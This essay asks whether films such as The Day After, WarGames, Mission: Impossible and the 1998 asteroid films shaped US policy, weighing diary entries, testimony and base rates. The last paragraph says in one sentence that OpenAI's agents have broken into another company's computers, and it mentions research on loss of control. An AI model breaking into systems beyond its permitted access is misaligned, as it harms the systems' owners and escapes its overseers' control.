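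In Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), American officials detect a nuclear missile of unknown origin heading for Chicago and have less than twenty minutes to try to stop it and decide whether to retaliate. The film's subject is close to that of *The Day After*, but hardly anyone who watches it remembers the Second World War. If researchers showed both films to randomly chosen viewers today and found that they still raised worry about nuclear war, living memory of the Second World War could not be essential to the effect. If the films did not raise worry, the result would be harder to interpret, since viewers in 2026 may be unmoved by *The Day After* just because its special effects look old-fashioned.

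## Cases in which a film reached officials

A film can influence policy without moving the public if a powerful official watches it. On 10 October 1983, six weeks before ABC broadcast *The Day After*, President Ronald Reagan watched a tape of it at Camp David. In *Diary Entry* (1983), he wrote that it was "very effective" and left him "greatly depressed". In 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles, and the film's admirers often give it some of the credit.

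People tell similar stories about computer security, AI and asteroids. In each case, the policy that followed the film may have been coming anyway, so it helps to ask whether it was already under way, whether an official acted differently after watching, and who reported this. An official's own note from the same day is better evidence than an aide's anecdote, which is better than a headline about the anecdote.

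### Reagan and The Day After

The diary entry is strong evidence that the film upset Reagan, but not that it changed his policy. He wrote that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". He already believed in deterrence, and he could not say whether the film would help the "anti nukes". Gizmodo concludes that Reagan thought the film confirmed his tough approach to the Soviet Union. That is a fair reading of the words about a deterrent, but his critics also wanted to prevent nuclear war, so the entry can be used to support either side.

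Reagan's later turn to arms control has other explanations. In March 1983, months before he saw the film, he had called on scientists to develop weapons that could shoot down Soviet missiles, so he was already looking for an alternative to retaliation. That September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the attack showed how much the world needed nuclear arms control, because a Soviet officer could make an even worse mistake with a nuclear weapon.

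Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber warfare, dates the change to Reagan's second term, especially after Gorbachev took power in 1985. In Kaplan's account, Reagan realised that American military tactics and his own rhetoric were making the Russians nervous and the world more dangerous. The treaty also required Soviet agreement, and *The Day After* cannot explain why the Soviet side, which walked out of talks in 1983, was ready to sign in 1987.

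The film may still have made Reagan more receptive to these later arguments. But he is not known to have attributed any order, question or meeting to it, and the mood it left him in may well have faded over four years.

### WarGames and computer security

The evidence that *WarGames* reached officials is much clearer. In the film, a teenager who thinks he has found a new computer game breaks into the main computer of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and nearly starts a third world war. Kaplan recounts that Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened.

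The following Wednesday, Reagan met his national security staff and 16 members of Congress to discuss a new missile and possible arms talks. He described the film's plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Some of the legislators suppressed smiles. A week later Vessey told him, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

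Fifteen months of memos, studies and meetings followed. On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a confidential directive on the security of telecommunications and computers. According to Kaplan, no president or White House directive had previously discussed what people now call cyber warfare.

In this case an official did act differently. Reagan interrupted a meeting about missiles to ask about hackers, and Vessey then had to find out the answer. Kaplan told the story more than thirty years later, but many people witnessed the exchange, and The War Zone links to a Reagan Library list of the films the president watched, which gives the date of the screening.

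The policy was not entirely new, however. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone who broke into one part of a shared network could get into the rest. *Notes on the Evolution of Computer Security Policy in the US Government* (Warner, 2015) starts its history of the subject in 1965. Near the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency, the Pentagon had also ordered the creation of a Computer Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

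Vessey could answer within a week because his staff took the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the NSA. Latham already knew how deeply the Americans and the Soviets had broken into each other's communications. He then drafted the directive, which put the NSA in charge of securing the country's computers and made him chairman of a new committee. Officials like him learned nothing about hacking from *WarGames*, but the president's question gave them a chance to act on what they knew.

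The plot was plausible because it came partly from the same experts. While writing the screenplay, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes asked Ware whether a hacker could reach NORAD's computer by telephone. Ware told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. His warning reached the president through a Hollywood film, 16 years after he gave it to a conference of computer scientists.

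A later account, New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), also credits Reagan's question with an anti-hacking law and notes that legislators watched clips of the film at their hearings. The clips may have helped, but they were shown at hearings on hacking that Congress had already decided to hold.

The directive did not last long. Congressman Jack Brooks objected that it gave a spy agency power over Americans' computers, and Congress passed his bill to take that power away. Kaplan writes that the issue then disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years, until a series of real intrusions during Bill Clinton's presidency brought it back. By then, senior officials had either forgotten the directive or never heard of it.

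A film can lead to a policy on one danger it depicts and not on another. *WarGames*, released a year before *The Terminator*, features both a hacker and an AI that, like Skynet, threatens nuclear war. Reagan asked about the hacker, and the directive dealt with hackers. The Pentagon had people who could confirm that part of the plot and draft a response.

### Biden and Mission: Impossible

In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (July 2023), an AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. President Joe Biden watched the film at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. On 30 October he signed an executive order on AI, and Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" him to do so.

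In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner traced this claim to an Associated Press interview with Reed. Reed actually said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. He also said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech.

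The Associated Press described months of meetings before the order. Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more, and he questioned technology executives and campaigners at several others. Popverse noted that the interview did not make clear when Biden watched the film, so readers could not tell how far work on the order had progressed by then.

The policy was therefore probably already under way, and no one has identified anything in it that Biden changed because of the film. The order dealt with privacy, discrimination, workers and competition as well as safety, so it looks more like the product of many meetings than of a film. Reed is a good witness to the screening, since he was there, but he did not say in his remark that the film caused the order. Drezner suspects that the faked images and voices affected Biden more than the film did, and that the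 film made a bigger impression on Reed than on Biden.

Some outlets were less careful in their headlines. *Entertainment Weekly* reported that Biden signed the order "after watching" the film, and the AV Club wrote that he had "apparently started taking AI seriously" because of it. Drezner found that such articles contained no information about the order beyond the original report. Still, the anecdote brought news of the order to people who read about films, and that publicity may have been a larger effect than the film's influence on the order's contents.

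### Asteroids and the films of 1998

The asteroid case is the most encouraging for advocates, because a government took an unprecedented danger seriously and dealt with much of it. A comet threatens Earth in *Deep Impact* (1998), and an asteroid does in *Armageddon* (1998). Breaking Defense (2013) presented *Armageddon* as the start of a sequence in which Congress held hearings, NASA's budget for finding asteroids rose from $1.5 million to $3 million, and the agency opened an office for the work. Popular Science's *What Hollywood gets wrong—and surprisingly right—about saving the world* makes the milder claim that the two films "arguably helped convince" some members of Congress.

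Scientists had been asking for such a programme for years. In *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, Chapman (1998) told a House subcommittee about the early studies, beginning with a 1981 workshop led by the geologist Gene Shoemaker. In *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, Morrison (2002) reminded the same subcommittee that its parent committee had called in 1991 for an assessment of the danger.

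| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1981 | Shoemaker's workshop studies the danger of impacts |
| 1991 | The House science committee says it is "only prudent" to assess the danger and prepare |
| 1992 | A NASA committee proposes the Spaceguard Survey, a search for dangerous asteroids and comets |
| July 1994 | Fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter |
| June 1995 | A second NASA committee recommends finding 90% of near-Earth objects wider than 1 km within 10 to 15 years |
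| March 1998 | Newspapers report that an asteroid might hit Earth in 2028, and astronomers rule it out the next day |
| May 1998 | *Deep Impact* opens, and the House subcommittee holds a hearing on 21 May |
| Summer 1998 | *Armageddon* opens, and NASA establishes its near-Earth object office |
| End of 2010 | NASA reaches the 90% goal |

*Most of the dates up to 1998 come from Chapman and Morrison.*

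*Armageddon* had not opened by the day of the hearing, so it cannot have caused the hearing by frightening people in cinemas. The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?*, published that day, described audiences flocking to *Deep Impact* and waiting for *Armageddon*. Trailers and publicity could have had some effect earlier, as they did for *The Day After Tomorrow*. *Deep Impact* had opened, but only about two weeks before, and government agencies rarely adopt a goal and find money for it that quickly.

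*Asteroids* (1998), a NASA memo about the hearing, mentions no film and shows that much of the decision had already been made. Carl Pilcher, a NASA official, testified that the agency had put the 90% goal in its strategic plan and doubled its search budget to $3 million. The subcommittee's chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, still complained that NASA could find $50 million for the vice president's project to transmit pictures of Earth, but not a few million to look for asteroids.

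Chapman's testimony mentioned *Deep Impact* mainly to correct it. He told the subcommittee that a comet as large as the one in the film was extremely unlikely to hit Earth and that little could be done about one. He used the film as a familiar example to explain the danger he thought worth addressing, an impact by an asteroid about a mile wide, which was far more likely and could still kill billions.

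#### Whether the films helped at all

Toby Ord gives the films a smaller role than the popular account does. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he says that scientists first won support from both parties in Congress, and that the comet's collision with Jupiter and then the films helped to "cement public interest". He thinks the scientists got "a bit lucky" with the timing.

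The order of events fits this account, but it also fits other explanations. The collision with Jupiter was real and left marks as large as Earth, and NASA formed its second committee afterwards at the request of Congress. *NASA’s NEAR-EARTH OBJECT (NEO) OBSERVATIONS PROGRAM*, a short official history, says the collision gave "significant impetus" to what became the search programme. The false alarm in March 1998 had also put asteroids on front pages around the world ten weeks before the hearing.

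The films could have helped in ways that official documents would not show. A hearing gets more attention while a film on its subject is in cinemas, and NASA would have found it awkward to break a promise made at such a hearing. Members of Congress may also have found the subject less embarrassing once their constituents were talking about it. But nobody in these records says a film changed their mind.

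If the films did increase support, they did not bring in much money. The 1995 plan called for $24 million over the first five years, or $4.8 million a year, and the doubled budget was more than a third below that annual figure. According to the official history, the 1998 programme lacked the resources to build its own network of telescopes. NASA reached the goal two years after the 2008 deadline.

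Fiction had an earlier and clearer influence on the astronomers. They took the name "Spaceguard" from a 1970s novel by Arthur C. Clarke, in which Project Spaceguard searches the sky for dangerous asteroids. Chapman credited the novel with introducing the idea of the survey, though the scientists still had to work out how to conduct one and spend years asking for money.

Ord was not optimistic about repeating this success with other existential risks. Asteroids were an unusually easy case because the physics was clear, one country could pay for the search with a tiny part of its budget, and no industry made money from leaving asteroids undiscovered. A law that slows AI companies is far more expensive and has powerful opponents, so a push that was enough for asteroids might achieve nothing for AI.

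A later policy change also followed a real event. NASA took on responsibility for defending the planet in 2016, after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, 2022).

### Films that changed nothing

People remember these cases because a policy followed. Ord called *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* the first asteroid films, but *Meteor* had come out in 1979. It is rarely mentioned in accounts of how Hollywood helped protect the Earth from asteroids.

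Reagan watched films regularly at Camp David, so almost anything he did as president came soon after one. Another *Diary Entry* (1983), from the weekend when he watched *The Day After*, records "The usual movies at night" without naming them. With so many films to choose from, people can find a source for almost any policy. New America mentions one theory that his missile defence plan came from *Murder in the Air*, a 1940 film in which he had starred and which featured a death ray, and another that it came from glass domes in novels he had read as a boy.

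Chance alone can easily produce such stories. Suppose a president watches ten films about different dangers, and the government has a 20% chance of acting on each danger within the next fifteen months whether or not he has seen the film. On average, two of the films will seem to have changed policy. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Journalists will write only about the films that were followed by action.

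This objection applies less to *WarGames*, because Reagan asked his question four days after seeing the film and Vessey's answer led to the directive. To estimate more fairly how often films affect policy, a researcher could start with the Reagan Library's list of what he watched, select every film about a danger the government could act on, and look for a question, memo or order in the following weeks. The researcher would also need to count policies on similar dangers that followed no film.

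*The Terminator* was very famous but had little visible effect on policy. It came out in October 1984, a month after Reagan signed the computer security directive, and for decades governments did very little about the risk of AI escaping human control. The film's reputation may have done some harm if it made disarmament groups slower to campaign against autonomous weapons.

Fame is evidently not enough to produce policy, but the lack of policy does not prove that the film had no influence. Until recently governments had little to regulate, because no AI could do anything like what Skynet does. If Reagan had asked his generals in 1984 whether a defence computer might decide to exterminate humanity, they could truthfully have said no. By contrast, when Reagan asked about hackers, Latham already knew that the danger was real and what he wanted to do about it.

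An official who asks about AI today would get a different answer. OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's computers, researchers are studying loss of control, and proposed laws would require safety tests. The situation is now more like it was when Reagan saw *WarGames*, although the AI companies have more money and influence than the hackers did.
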